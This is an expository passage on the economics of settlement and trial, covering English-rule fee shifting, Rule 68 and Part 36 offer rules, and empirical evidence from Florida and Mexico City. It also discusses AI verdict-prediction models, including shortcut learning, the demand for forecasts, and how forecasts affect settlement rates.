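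### When one side knows more

In the main screening example, the electrician knows p, which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and half the cases go to trial. Under the English rule, he will pay up to p(J + C) to avoid a trial, which is worth p(J + C) − C to the shopkeeper. These are the same expressions as before with J + C in place of J and all the costs on her side, so

trial rate = 1 − C/(w(J + C))

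With w = 0.4, the rate rises from 50% to 58%. He now has private knowledge of who will probably pay the lawyers as well as who will probably win, so the range of the shopkeeper's uncertainty widens from 100 to 120. She demands 52 instead of 50, and her average result falls from 35 to about 32.

The rule makes no difference if only the size of the award is uncertain. In the signalling example, the electrician admits fault, and only the shopkeeper knows whether she lost 60 or 100. Under the English rule, he will certainly pay both sides' costs, so every amount in the example rises by 10. She demands 80 for the small loss or 120 for the large one. To keep a shopkeeper with a small loss honest, he has to refuse the large demand with a probability r that satisfies

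80 ≥ 120(1 − r) + 60r

which again means that r must be at least 2/3. The same is true if liability is in doubt but both sides agree on the odds. They then also agree on how the costs will be split on average, and the split doesn't affect the trial rate.

Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno (2016) point out in *Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules* that this result holds only if the costs don't depend on the award. If a court makes the defendant pay costs only when the award is above 80, the shopkeeper can also use her private knowledge of her loss to judge who is likely to pay them.

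They also found that the English rule needn't cause more trials when both sides hold private evidence. In their model, as in Friedman and Wittman's, the two sides bid simultaneously. Each knows that the other has evidence too, and adjusts its bid for the cost rule. As a result, the rule changes the size of settlements but not the share of cases that settle. This holds for rules that switch the costs from one side to the other at set thresholds, but rules that change each side's share gradually with the evidence discourage settlement.

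A newer computer model could test how far such results depend on their assumptions. In *Modeling Fee Shifting with Computational Game Theory*, Abramowicz (2025) divides the possible values in a bargaining model into discrete steps and uses linear programming to find equilibria. This makes it easier to add risk aversion, or to drop the assumption that the side with the stronger case also has better information. But such games can have many equilibria, so if the trial rate differs after a rule changes, the rule may have caused the difference or the program may just have found a different equilibrium.

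### Which claims people bring

These comparisons hold the set of lawsuits fixed, but the cost rule also affects who sues. If a trial costs each side 10, a claim for 100 is worth taking to trial under the American rule when p is above 0.1. Under the English rule, p has to be above 0.167, so the rule discourages some claims that are unlikely to win.

The English rule encourages small, strong claims. If the shopkeeper is owed only 5, she loses money by going to trial under the American rule even if she is certain to win. Under the English rule, a trial is worthwhile if her chance of winning is above 0.8. Katz shows more generally that, when both sides have equal costs, the English rule makes more claims worth bringing if each side's cost is more than half the sum at stake, and fewer if it is less.

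The English rule therefore encourages some strong claims that cost more to try than they are worth, though it may be fair to let people bring them.

The English rule also makes suing riskier. A claim for 100 leaves the shopkeeper with either 90 or −10 under the American rule, but either 100 or −20 under the English rule. People who dislike risk may drop good claims or settle them for less to avoid the larger loss. The difference hardly matters to an insurance company that handles thousands of claims.

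### How much they spend

The English rule also encourages both sides to spend more, because they are fighting over the costs as well as the award and each hopes the other will pay. If both think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, each extra dollar she spends costs her only 10 cents on average.

Let pₓ be the increase in her chance of winning from one more dollar of spending. Under the American rule, she keeps spending until pₓJ = 1, when another dollar adds only a dollar to her expected award. Under the English rule, she continues until

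pₓ(J + C) = 1 − p

The left side is now larger and the right side is smaller, and both changes lead her to spend more. The electrician faces a similar condition.

Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant are fighting over 100, and the plaintiff's chance of winning is 0.3 plus 0.4 times her share of their combined spending. Under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs, each spends 10. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, each spends 33, and neither gains an advantage because they still spend equal amounts. Charles Plott showed in 1987 that spending under the English rule would grow without limit if spending alone decided who won. In practice, limits on recoverable costs restrain spending. Katz estimated from data on American lawsuits that switching to the English rule would raise spending per case by about 125%.

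That increase is large enough to reverse the effect on settlement. Higher costs make a trial worse for the two sides combined. In both models above, a rise in the total cost from 20 to 25 is enough to make the trial rate the same under the two rules. If the total rises by 125%, to 45, two optimists go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 0.31. In the screening example, the trial rate is 22% instead of 50%, but each trial costs so much more that average spending on trials is still about 10 per dispute.

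Katz reports that John Hause simulated these effects and found more settlement under the English rule, and that Donohue found more trials when he used the same model with values he considered more realistic.

The English rule can discourage spending meant only to burden the other side. Under the American rule, the shopkeeper gained 7 by threatening a pointless discovery request that would cost the two sides 16. Under the English rule, she would pay all 16 if she lost, so with a chance of winning of p = 0.6, the same threat gains her only 1.6.

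### A price on refusing an offer

Courts can also assign costs based on the parties' settlement offers. An offer-of-settlement rule charges costs to a party who refuses an offer and then does no better at trial.

In American federal courts, *Rule 68* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2022) lets a defendant make a formal offer at least 14 days before trial. The plaintiff has 14 days to accept. If she refuses and then wins no more than the offer, she must pay the costs that arise after the offer was made.

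These costs usually include court fees, copying and similar expenses, but not lawyers' fees. Suppose the electrician offers 50, the shopkeeper refuses, and the court awards her 40. If each side then spends 1 on such expenses, she has to pay his 1 and can't recover her own. The rule therefore adds only 2 to what she loses by refusing. Defendants rarely use the rule, and according to Shelton (2012), its short text often leaves them unsure how it works.

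The penalty can be much larger in civil rights cases, where a separate law makes losing defendants pay the plaintiff's lawyers. In *Marek v. Chesny*, a father sued police officers over his son's death. The officers offered $100,000, including costs and lawyers' fees up to that point. The father refused, won $60,000 at trial, and then asked for $171,692 in costs and fees, according to the U.S. Supreme Court.

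The court ruled in 1985 that the lawyers' fees counted as costs under Rule 68. About $32,000 of the bill was for work done before the offer, so he could recover $92,000 including damages, which was $8,000 less than the offer he had turned down. The officers didn't have to pay for the roughly $140,000 of legal work his side did after the offer.

Rule 68 can penalize a plaintiff who refuses a settlement offer and then wins only a dollar, but not one who refuses and wins nothing. In *Delta Air Lines v. August* (1981), a former employee who claimed discrimination refused the airline's $450 offer and lost. The Supreme Court held that the rule didn't apply because it covers only plaintiffs who win a judgment smaller than the offer. A judge can still order a losing plaintiff to pay ordinary court costs.

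England and Wales have a stronger rule, Part 36 of the Civil Procedure Rules. It grew out of payment into court, in which a defendant deposited the money he was offering with a court officer. Under Part 36, either side can make an offer, and the other side normally has at least 21 days to accept it without penalty.

Suppose the fire happened in Leeds, with the amounts in thousands of pounds. The electrician offers 60, the shopkeeper refuses, and the court awards her 50. Each side spends 2 on legal costs before the deadline for accepting the offer and 8 afterward. He pays her first 2, but she pays both sides' later costs, which total 16. This leaves her with 34, when accepting the offer would have left her with 60. If he had made no offer, she would have received 50 and all her costs.

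Katz notes that letting plaintiffs make offers achieves nothing if they already recover their costs whenever they win. Part 36 therefore adds a bonus. If the shopkeeper offers to accept 60, the electrician refuses, and the court awards the shopkeeper 70, the electrician normally has to pay her an extra 10% of the award, or 7, plus higher interest and a larger share of her costs. Judges can reduce penalties that would be unjust.

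### Why tying costs to the offer can work

The English rule, under which the loser pays both sides' legal fees, left the trial rate unchanged when only the size of the award was uncertain. *Pretrial Bargaining and the Design of Fee-Shifting Rules* (Spier, 1994) showed that a rule that shifts fees based on how the award compares with the settlement offer can reduce the trial rate.

Suppose the electrician admits fault, and only the shopkeeper knows her loss, which can be anything from 60 to 100. The electrician makes a single offer. A trial costs each side 10, and the court awards 20 too much or 20 too little with equal probability.

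Under the American rule, the defendant offers 70. The half of shopkeepers with losses of up to 80 accept, and the rest go to trial. Now suppose the shopkeeper must pay both sides' costs if the award is no higher than the offer, and the defendant must pay them if it is higher. His best offer rises to 80. At trial, a shopkeeper with a loss of 90 would be equally likely to get 110 with no costs or 70 − 20 = 50. The average is 80, the same as the offer, so she accepts. Only the quarter of shopkeepers with losses above 90 go to trial.

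The defendant offers more because a higher offer is harder to beat, which makes him less likely to have to pay the costs of the remaining trials. Under the plain English rule, he would pay those costs regardless of his offer, so he would not have this reason to offer more.

Now suppose the shopkeeper privately knows her chance of winning, and the award if she wins is certain to be 100. Any offer between 0 and 100 is better for her than losing and worse than winning, so whoever loses the trial pays both sides' costs. The offer-based rule is then the same as the English rule and has the same effect on settlement. The table gives the trial rates when each side's costs are 10 and her chance of winning ranges from 0.2 to 0.6.

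| What only one side knows | American rule | English rule | Offer-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Size of the award | 50% | 50% | 25% |

In Spier's settlement game, too, an offer-based rule increases settlement when the private information is about damages and reduces it when the information is about who will win. She also considered all possible bargaining procedures and found that the best cost rule depends on how close the award is to what the two sides proposed before trial.

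The example depends on uncertainty about the award as well as private information about damages. If the court always awarded the exact loss, every shopkeeper would know whether she would beat the offer, and the offer-based rule would leave the trial rate at 50%. The costs must also be large enough to matter, which they rarely are under Rule 68. The example also leaves out optimism. If both sides are too confident that the award will favor them, each expects the other to pay the penalty, and an offer-based rule can make them less willing to settle.

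### Florida's experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Florida, which applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. Doctors had sought the rule to discourage weak claims, but by 1985 they were campaigning against it, after a court ordered one of them to pay a patient's lawyers several million dollars.

Edward Snyder and James Hughes published a study of the experiment in 1990 and followed it with *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995). Helland and Yoon later analyzed a larger set of insurance records. The table gives figures from both research teams.

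| Outcome | Snyder and Hughes, English rule | Snyder and Hughes, American rule | Helland and Yoon, English rule | Helland and Yoon, American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff dropped the claim | 53.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| Settled, if not dropped | 87.6% | 81.1% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Plaintiff won at trial | 21.6% | 11.4% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

Both studies found that plaintiffs won more often at trial under the English rule, but they differ on whether the rule increased or reduced settlement. Their settlement rates differ partly because Helland and Yoon included only claims that patients had filed in court. But when Helland and Yoon used a sample closer to the earlier study's, they still found less settlement under the English rule. They suggest that the results may conflict because they counted summary judgments as trials, and because the earlier study included American-rule cases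 from the mid-1970s, when settlement was rarer anyway.

It is also hard to tell whether the English rule led to stronger claims or just sent different claims to trial. Helland and Yoon therefore calculated the best and worst cases. If the English rule only ever adds trials, about a fifth of the trials under it were extra. In the worst case for the rule, those were the trials with the highest awards. With that top fifth removed, the median award was still about $335,000 in 2011 dollars, compared with $225,000 under the American rule. The average award could have gone up or down.

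The average settlement was about $321,000 under the English rule and at most $268,000 for comparable American-rule cases. If both sides have equal costs and split the gains from settling evenly, the English rule raises the settlement of a given claim only when the plaintiff's chance of winning is above 50%, and these plaintiffs won far fewer than half their trials. Unless the settled claims were much stronger than the tried ones, the higher average probably reflects better claims, not just the addition of lawyers' fees.

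These calculations assume that any two parties who would settle under the English rule would also settle under the American rule. That follows from the basic models, but it can fail if the English rule makes the parties spend much more. Snyder and Hughes found that the English rule raised defendants' costs by about $13,000 per trial in 1980 dollars, while Helland and Yoon found no clear increase. Helland and Yoon also checked what happens if the rule affects which claims plaintiffs drop, and in *Multilevel Selection in Litigation Data* they conclude that some of the earlier findings may not hold under the most extreme assumptions about selection.

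The basic prediction has some support outside Florida. Katz describes a study by Gary Fournier and Thomas Zuehlke of federal cases filed between 1979 and 1981, in which cases under the English rule were less likely to settle. But the cases under that rule involved different kinds of claim from the rest, and those claims may have been harder to settle for other reasons.

### Evidence on offers

Most American states have an offer-of-settlement rule. Some let either side make offers, and a few make the refusing side pay lawyers' fees, according to Butler Snow's *50 State Survey*. New Jersey strengthened its rule in the 1990s by adding lawyers' fees to the penalty. Albert Yoon and Tom Baker compared an insurer's cases there with its cases in nearby states and found that the stronger rule shortened lawsuits and lowered the insurer's legal fees. Shorter lawsuits can save money even if the rule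 doesn't change how many cases eventually settle.

Don Coursey and Linda Stanley compared the rules directly in a 1988 laboratory experiment that Katz describes. They had pairs of students divide tokens worth money. If a pair couldn't agree, a random draw divided the tokens and the pair paid a fine of 40% of the tokens' value. Students settled more often when the one who did worse in the draw paid the whole fine than when they shared it. They settled most often under a version of Rule 68, in which the plaintiff paid the whole fine if the draw gave her no more than the defendant's last offer.

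Both students knew the odds, so the experiment left out optimism and private information, through which the English rule causes trials in the models. It mainly shows that people will settle to avoid a larger gamble. In another experiment, Peter Coughlan and Charles Plott let participants choose how much to spend at trial. Participants spent more under the English rule but went to trial less often, as the spending argument predicts.

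Surveys of lawyers suggest that an offer-based rule may affect one side more than the other. Katz reports that when David Anderson and Thomas Rowe asked lawyers about hypothetical cases, a stronger Rule 68 raised the maximum defendants would offer but barely changed the minimum plaintiffs would accept. In civil rights cases, where plaintiffs could already recover their lawyers' fees, it lowered that minimum. The lawyers had no money at stake, so real clients might respond differently.

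### Matching the rule to the dispute

A cost rule can change the amount of a settlement without changing how many cases settle. When a trial would cost the shopkeeper 5 and the electrician 25, an even split under the American rule gives her 70 for a claim worth 60 on average. Under the English rule, the settlement range runs from 48 to 78, so an even split gives her 63. The electrician pays less extra for having the more expensive lawyer. If both sides agree about p, they settle under either rule.

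To predict whether a rule will also change the number of settlements, its designer has to know what the two sides are uncertain about. An offer-based penalty suits a dispute in which one side knows more about the damages. If the private information or disagreement is about who will win, both that penalty and the English rule tend to cause more trials, unless the parties respond by spending much more or strongly dislike risk. A cap on recoverable costs limits the spending but also weakens the penalty for refusing a good offer.

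Many disputes involve both kinds of uncertainty, and a single cost rule may help with one problem while making the other worse. A court can separate them by deciding liability before damages. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, once a court has found the electrician liable, he can make a Rule 68 offer before the hearing on how much he owes.

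## Predicting verdicts by machine, and whether it ends trials

Cost rules leave both sides guessing what a court will do. If the shopkeeper and the electrician could both learn from software how their trial would end, neither could be too optimistic or know more about the result than the other. Companies already sell forecasts to lawyers, insurers and investors who fund lawsuits.

A forecast can cover who will win, how much the court will award, how long the case will take, or how a particular judge tends to rule. Most research is about who will win. Awards get less attention, though *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) introduces a test of how well models predict the sums that the European Court of Human Rights awards for harm other than financial loss.

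### Predicting a verdict or reading it?

Early systems for predicting verdicts seemed impressive. In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues used word patterns to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and were correct about 79% of the time, according to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026). A year later, Daniel Katz and colleagues predicted US Supreme Court outcomes with 70.2% accuracy, as Tilleke & Gibbins (2023) report.

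But many such systems, including the one Aletras built, are trained on text that a court published after deciding the case. A judge who has ruled against a worker may write that the worker "failed to establish" something, and a model can predict the ruling from that phrase alone. When Masha Medvedeva and colleagues instead used documents from before the judgment, their predictions in European human rights cases were less accurate.

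*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) used 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals to measure the problem. The models read a brief description of each claim and a summary of the facts, then predicted a win, a loss or some other result. The summaries came from the judgments, although the instructions for writing them were to leave out the outcome.

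Each model received a score from 0 to 1 that gave the three results equal weight. A simple model that counted three-word phrases scored 0.62. DeepSeek, a large language model, scored 0.47 with no examples and 0.54 with five. Two legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 0.51. But a model that used only 200 suspicious phrases, 4% of the phrases in the full model, scored 0.56, so it beat the experts largely by using clues to a decision already made.

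Retraining the full model without those phrases barely lowered its score. Watson and colleagues conclude that the remaining text contains useful information about the disputes themselves. That may be right, but some hindsight probably remains. A language model chose the 200 phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with its labels only 53% of the time. Deleting phrases also doesn't change which facts the judge chose to mention.

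Language models may also have seen the decisions during training. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 among other models, found no sign that models did better on decisions they could have seen, but couldn't rule out memorization. *ChJGBench* (2026) tests how well models write Chinese court judgments. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average scores, and models generally did worse on civil cases than on criminal ones.

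### Forecasts of pending cases

A fairer test uses only what the parties had filed by the date of the forecast. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 American states. A language model extracted information from each filing, and a separate statistical model then estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The researchers trained the statistical model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

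The model predicted the outcome correctly for 61% of filings, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". When it put the chance of a win or a loss above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time, but only about one filing in twenty had such a prediction. The most useful information was how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases. The identities of the judge and the law firms added little.

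These figures don't directly give p, the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Suppose the model gives the shopkeeper a 20% chance of a win, 30% of a loss and 50% of a settlement. If she doesn't settle, her chance of winning seems to be 40%, but that figure comes from past cases that didn't settle, which may differ from hers.

A system trained only on verdicts has the same problem. In the main screening example, plaintiffs would have won 40% of all cases but won only 30% of those that went to trial, so the system would put their chance of winning at 30%. If both sides trusted it, they would still settle, but for about 10 less than the claim was worth.

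### Who would buy a forecast?

Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, starts with an ideal product that always predicts the verdict correctly and lets any buyer prove what it predicted.

Suppose the shopkeeper and the electrician agree that p = 0.6, with J = 100. A trial would cost her 10 and him 20. The settlement range runs from 50 to 80, and they settle at the midpoint, 65.

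If she buys a forecast and it shows that she will win, she shows it to him. The settlement range is now 90 to 120, so they settle for 105. If it shows that she will lose, she keeps it to herself, but he knows she bought one and infers from her silence that it was unfavourable. He refuses to pay, and she drops the case because a trial would cost her 10 and win her nothing. This is the same unravelling as in the discovery models, except that the evidence is a forecast instead of a log.

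If he buys the forecast instead, he shows it to her only if it predicts that she will lose, so when he stays silent she correctly infers that it predicts she will win. Whoever buys it, she gets 105 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, an average of 63.

That is 2 less than the 65 they would have agreed on without a forecast, so he would pay up to 2 for one and she would pay up to 2 to avoid it. The 65 includes an extra 5 that he pays because a trial would cost him more than it would cost her. In the 40% of cases where the forecast is that she will lose, she can no longer threaten him with a trial and doesn't get the extra 5, which lowers her average settlement by 2.

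Now suppose a forecast costs 1. If he buys it, he expects to pay 64 in total and she expects to get 63. Both would rather settle for 63.5 before he buys it. So he doesn't buy the forecast, but being able to buy it lowers the settlement from 65 to 63.5. Gans suggests that this is why companies sell subscriptions instead of single forecasts. A law firm that subscribes doesn't yet know which side of the next dispute it will be on.

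Things change if the two sides start with different beliefs. Suppose she puts her chance of winning at 0.7 and he puts it at 0.3. The gap of 0.4 is above C/J, which is 0.3, so without a forecast they go to trial. She expects to gain 60 from it, and he expects to lose 50.

With a forecast, she expects to receive 0.7 × 105 = 73.5 and he expects to pay 0.3 × 105 = 31.5. The forecast is worth 13.5 to her and 18.5 to him, so at a price of 15, he buys it and she doesn't. They won't settle before he buys it, because each is confident that it will prove the other wrong. She wants at least 73.5, and he will pay at most 31.5 + 15 = 46.5. Once he has the forecast, they avoid a trial, because they settle for 105 if it predicts that she will win and she drops the case if it doesn't.

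At a price below 13.5, both sides would be willing to buy a forecast, but each would prefer that the other pay for it. Gans rules out this problem by assuming a condition, which these numbers don't meet, and leaves open what would happen if the two sides bought a forecast together.

Gans expects the main results to survive if forecasts are imperfect, but accuracy matters a lot when beliefs differ. Suppose both sides accept that a forecast is right 70% of the time, whichever side it favors. If it predicts a win for the plaintiff, she raises her estimate of winning from 0.7 to 0.84, and the defendant raises his estimate of her winning from 0.3 to 0.5. The gap is still 0.34, so they go to trial. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, their estimates become 0.90 and 0.63, and the gap of 0.27 is small enough that they can settle.

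Silence also becomes harder to interpret. If she doesn't know whether he has a forecast, or whether he would trust an uncertain one, she may learn nothing from his silence. Subscriptions could make this worse, since a firm can consult the software without anyone else knowing.

### Cheaper forecasts and cheaper trials

AI may also do much of the lawyers' work, which would make trials cheaper. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, argues that this will lead to more trials, because lower costs narrow the range of settlements that both sides would accept.

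The trial-rate formula from the screening model, 1 − C/(wJ), includes both effects. Better forecasts reduce w, the spread of chances that the uninformed side considers possible. Cheaper legal work reduces C. With J = 100:

| Change | Spread (w) | Trial cost (C) | Trial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 20 | 50% |
| Better forecasts | 0.2 | 20 | 0% |
| Cheaper trials | 0.4 | 10 | 75% |
| Both | 0.2 | 10 | 50% |

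Halving the spread alone ends trials, but halving the cost of a trial as well returns the number of trials to its original level. Likewise, in the optimism model, halving both the cost of a trial and the spread of the two sides' expected awards leaves the trial rate unchanged.

Thompson cites an estimate that generative AI speeds up legal tasks by 12–32%. If trial costs fell by that much and forecasts didn't improve, the trial rate in the first row would rise from 50% to 56–66%. Better forecasts would have to shrink the spread by the same percentage as costs to prevent any rise.

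But the cost of a trial may not fall much. In the spending example under the American rule, each side spent 10 because its chance of winning depended on its share of total spending. If AI doubled what every dollar could buy, each side would still spend 10 but file twice as many arguments. Thompson's prediction is more likely to be right where courts limit how much the parties can file, or where extra work stops being useful.

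Cheaper trials would also lead people to bring new claims. If the shopkeeper's cost fell from 10 to 5, a claim for 100 would be worth taking to court once the chance of winning exceeded 0.05, rather than 0.1. So the number of trials could rise even if the share of disputes that reach trial stayed the same.

Thompson adds that AI could prevent some disputes by helping people write more complete contracts. But cheap litigation may lead people to leave gaps in contracts for courts to fill later, so the number of contract disputes could rise or fall overall. Accidents between strangers involve no contract, so Thompson expects more litigation over them.

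According to Gans, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon argued in 2024 that AI could settle some important disagreements. *Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?* (Casey and Niblett, 2020) examines what happens when algorithms help or replace judges. If both sides could run the same program as the court, they would no longer need to predict how a judge would apply the law. They could still disagree about which facts to enter, and they would settle less readily if an automated trial cost almost nothing.

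### What happened in a real court

The best evidence on whether forecasts produce settlements comes from Mexico City's labor court, where dismissed workers sue their former employers for severance pay. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) gave forecasts to randomly chosen parties in ongoing cases there.

About 55% of cases in this court settled, compared with 80–90% in richer countries. Both sides were very optimistic. In the first phase of the study, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%. In the optimism model, this means p₁ was 0.79 and p₂ was 0.32. Many workers didn't know what their own lawsuits asked for.

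The researchers first trained their forecasting models on 2,158 finished cases and later on 5,005. The models used facts from the worker's initial filing, such as wages, working hours, time in the job and the payments claimed. In the first phase, both sides received the same sheet, which listed the chances of a settlement, a ruling with or without payment, and the worker dropping the case or letting it expire. It also listed the average payment for each ending and the share of cases still open after three years.

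In the second phase, both sides' sheets gave the expected settlement. The worker's sheet also showed how often workers collected nothing, and the employer's showed how much winning workers collected on average. A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining the numbers. In the third phase, the researchers gave forecasts to dismissed workers who had come to the court for information but hadn't yet sued.

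| Phase | When people got the forecast | Settled without it | Increase with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | At any hearing | 6% the same day | About 5 points |
| 2 (2016–17) | At the first hearing | 16% the same day | 3.9 points |
| 3 (2017–18) | Before suing | 39% within two months | 6.4 points |

The increase in the second phase narrowly missed statistical significance at the 10% level, but it was similar in size to the increase in the first. The peer-reviewed version, *Information and bargaining through agents* (2024), describes the effect as a near doubling of settlement rates. A leaflet that only advertised the court's free conciliation service had no effect, so the numbers themselves seem to have mattered.

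Workers attended just 18% of hearings and usually left the matter to their lawyers. When they were there to see the forecast, it raised same-day settlement by 15.5 percentage points in the first phase and 14.1 in the second. When only the lawyer attended, the effect was close to zero. In *Bargaining through Agents Podcast Transcript* (2025), from the Oxford research center CSAE, Seira said he hadn't expected this.

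Some of the workers' lawyers may not have wanted their clients to know the forecast. Private lawyers typically charged about $100 to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. A lawyer with thirty open cases can wait years and absorb some losses, but a worker who has just lost her job has only one case and needs the money now, so she may want a settlement that her lawyer would turn down. Among workers who attended and had private lawyers, the forecast raised the settlement rate by 19 percentage points. The much smaller group with public lawyers, who earned a fixed wage, showed no significant effect.

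Workers weren't randomly assigned to attend, so those who came may have been more willing to settle. Sadka and colleagues checked for this using the time of the hearing, which the court assigned at random. Workers were more likely to come to the earliest and latest hearings, and using this pattern to correct for who chose to attend hardly changed the result.

The researchers checked the court's records again about 42 months later. Among cases where the worker had attended, the forecast's effect on settlement had fallen only from 13 percentage points to 11, so the forecast had led to settlements that wouldn't otherwise have happened, not just earlier ones. Settlement didn't rise in cases where the worker had been absent, which suggests that those workers' lawyers didn't pass the forecast on later.

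The extra settlements mostly replaced rulings that would have left the worker with nothing. Workers' average award didn't clearly change, but the typical worker who attended did better.

Whether the forecast worked by reducing workers' optimism is less clear. Workers in the third phase put their chance of winning at 89%, and seeing the forecast lowered that by only 6 percentage points. In the optimism model, such a small change would rarely create a settlement range. Some workers may have learned more from the expected payments in the forecast. In past cases, more than half of the workers who won in court never collected any money, so a prediction of the verdict alone would have left out the most useful information.

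The forecasts had the training problem described earlier. They were based on finished cases, and 29% of the cases filed in 2011 and 2012 were still open, so slow cases were missing. The researchers warned the parties about this, but argue that it hardly affected the expected settlements because cases that settle usually do so within two years.

Most people who received a forecast still didn't settle that day. A further 38% of cases settled over the next three and a half years, with or without a forecast. The experiment shows that a rough forecast can prevent some litigation, but not what effect a perfect forecast would have.

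### Would perfect prediction end trials?

If both sides had the same perfect forecast and trusted it, neither optimism nor private information about the verdict could cause a trial, but those conditions are harder to meet than they seem.

If both sides know only that p is 0.4 on average, they settle. Suppose instead that the electrician alone buys a forecast that tells him where her chance of winning lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If she knows he has it and can make one final demand, he gains nothing by showing it to her, as with his log. The case is then the same as the main screening example, in which half the cases go to trial. A forecast that only one side can see creates the same private information that discovery is supposed to remove.

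If each side buys its own forecast, the two forecasts can also disagree, and that gap can cause a trial just as a gap between the sides' own estimates can. Very accurate forecasts would make this rare. For example, if the predicted awards vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 and a trial costs 20, only about 0.2% of cases go to trial. But lawyers may try several programs and show the other side only the most favorable result, as people do with other evidence. A shared forecast from a neutral source would avoid this if both sides agreed beforehand to accept it.

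A forecast also depends on the facts it is given. *LexPilot* (2026) points out that prediction methods generally assume a professionally written description of the case, while people seeking legal advice leave things out. The shopkeeper can't enter the contents of a log she has never seen. Even if both sides entered everything they knew, they might disagree about whether the electrician tested the circuit, and the forecast would then have to predict whom the jury would believe.

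Better information might not help much in the hardest cases. When Lera and colleagues gave their model more information about the facts, similar cases, judges and lawyers, its accuracy rose by up to nine points in cases of low or medium difficulty but not at all in the most difficult ones. After the researchers adjusted for case length, forecasts also didn't become more certain as a case went on. They can't tell whether the law was unclear in the most difficult cases or the record lacked important facts. A fact that one side knows could in principle be given to the model, but if the judge could reasonably rule either way, more information may not improve the forecast.

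Predictable cases also don't always settle. Lera and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the easiest cases settled, compared with more than half of somewhat harder ones and about a third of the hardest. Part of this pattern comes from how they measured difficulty, since settlement was one of the outcomes they were predicting. But it makes sense that a plaintiff who is nearly certain to lose would get no offer, and that a defendant who is nearly certain to lose might not bother to respond.

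Finally, forecasting programs learn from past decisions, so they could become less reliable if their forecasts led parties to settle and courts made fewer new decisions. Suppose the fire started in a kind of battery that no court has considered. A program trained on earlier fire cases can only guess which of them a judge would find similar. If the two sides settle based on that guess, the next parties with a dispute over the same kind of battery will have no ruling to rely on either. Programs that learn from settlements would then be learning from their own earlier guesses, with no verdict to correct a mistake.

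The law could also stop improving. Thompson draws on two 1977 articles, by Paul Rubin and George Priest, which argue that wasteful rules cost people more, so people challenge them more often and courts gradually replace them. If cheap litigation increases the number of challenges, accident law should improve faster. If forecasts instead lead the challengers to settle, a bad rule could last for decades, and the forecasts would be accurate partly because nobody was challenging the rule.

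## Why well-informed parties still go to trial

Suppose the shopkeeper and the electrician share a perfect forecast that p = 0.6. With J = 100 and trial costs of 10 each, any payment between 50 and 70 is better for both than a trial. They may still go to trial for reasons that forecasting can't resolve.

### Stalling until the plaintiff sues

Before the shopkeeper sues, delay costs the electrician nothing. He keeps the money while they talk, and if she misses the legal deadline for suing, he never has to pay. Hubbard models this in two stages. In the first, they take turns making offers, and she can end the stage by paying a fee to file a lawsuit. In the second, they keep bargaining, but both now pay lawyers, and a trial decides the case if they haven't settled by a fixed date. He can also give up and pay the full claim by default.

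Once the plaintiff sues, she and the defendant settle for 60. If filing costs her 1, suing leaves her with 59, so both would gain from settling for something between 59 and 60 before she files. But suppose each offer takes a month and both discount money by 1% a month. If she asks for 59.5, he can refuse and offer 58.41 a month later. She would accept, because refusing would mean filing a month after that, and 59 a month later is worth only 58.41. Paying 58.41 in a month is equivalent to paying 57.83 today, so he won't pay more than 57.83 now. She does better by suing at once, which leaves her with 59.

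In this example, they settle without a lawsuit only if the talks cost him at least about 1.2 a month more than they cost her. Hubbard expects this where people deal with each other repeatedly and stalling damages a person's reputation.

After she sues, delay costs him money too, so he immediately settles or defaults. The model therefore explains why people file lawsuits, but not why any lawsuits reach trial.

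Hubbard's evidence comes from debt collection, where the two sides often have nothing to disagree about. The figures cover 2010 to 2015.

| Cases | Number closed | Ended in default | Went to full trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, debt | 46,125 | 40.5% | 17.4% |
| Taiwan, other | 168,897 | 9.8% | 48.0% |
| US federal courts, debt | 13,659 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| US federal courts, other | 574,451 | 3.0% | 0.8% |

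In the American debt cases, the federal government sued to collect student loans and overpaid benefits. Hubbard argues that defendants who never respond aren't contesting anything, so neither close odds nor hidden facts can explain why these cases became lawsuits.

But a default doesn't prove that the debtor was stalling. According to Temple Law School's *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases* (2023), some people missed their hearings because court staff sent them to the wrong room, or because the debt collector told them they didn't need to come. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) reports that fewer than 10% of defendants in debt cases had a lawyer. Other debtors may have had no money. The model also doesn't explain the 17.4% of Taiwanese debt cases that went to trial.

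One remedy is prejudgment interest, which is interest on an award for the time before the judgment. It removes the gain from delay only if it covers the whole period. When Hubbard wrote in 2018, Illinois allowed it only on contract claims for a fixed sum. California allowed it on other contract claims too, but only for the time after the plaintiff sued.

Even full interest may not be enough to make the shopkeeper wait. If a trial would cost her 5 and the electrician 25, they would settle for 70 after she sued. Interest compensates her for delay on the 60 she expects from the court, but not on the extra 10 she gets because a trial would cost him more, so she still sues at once.

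### When a trial is worth more than it costs

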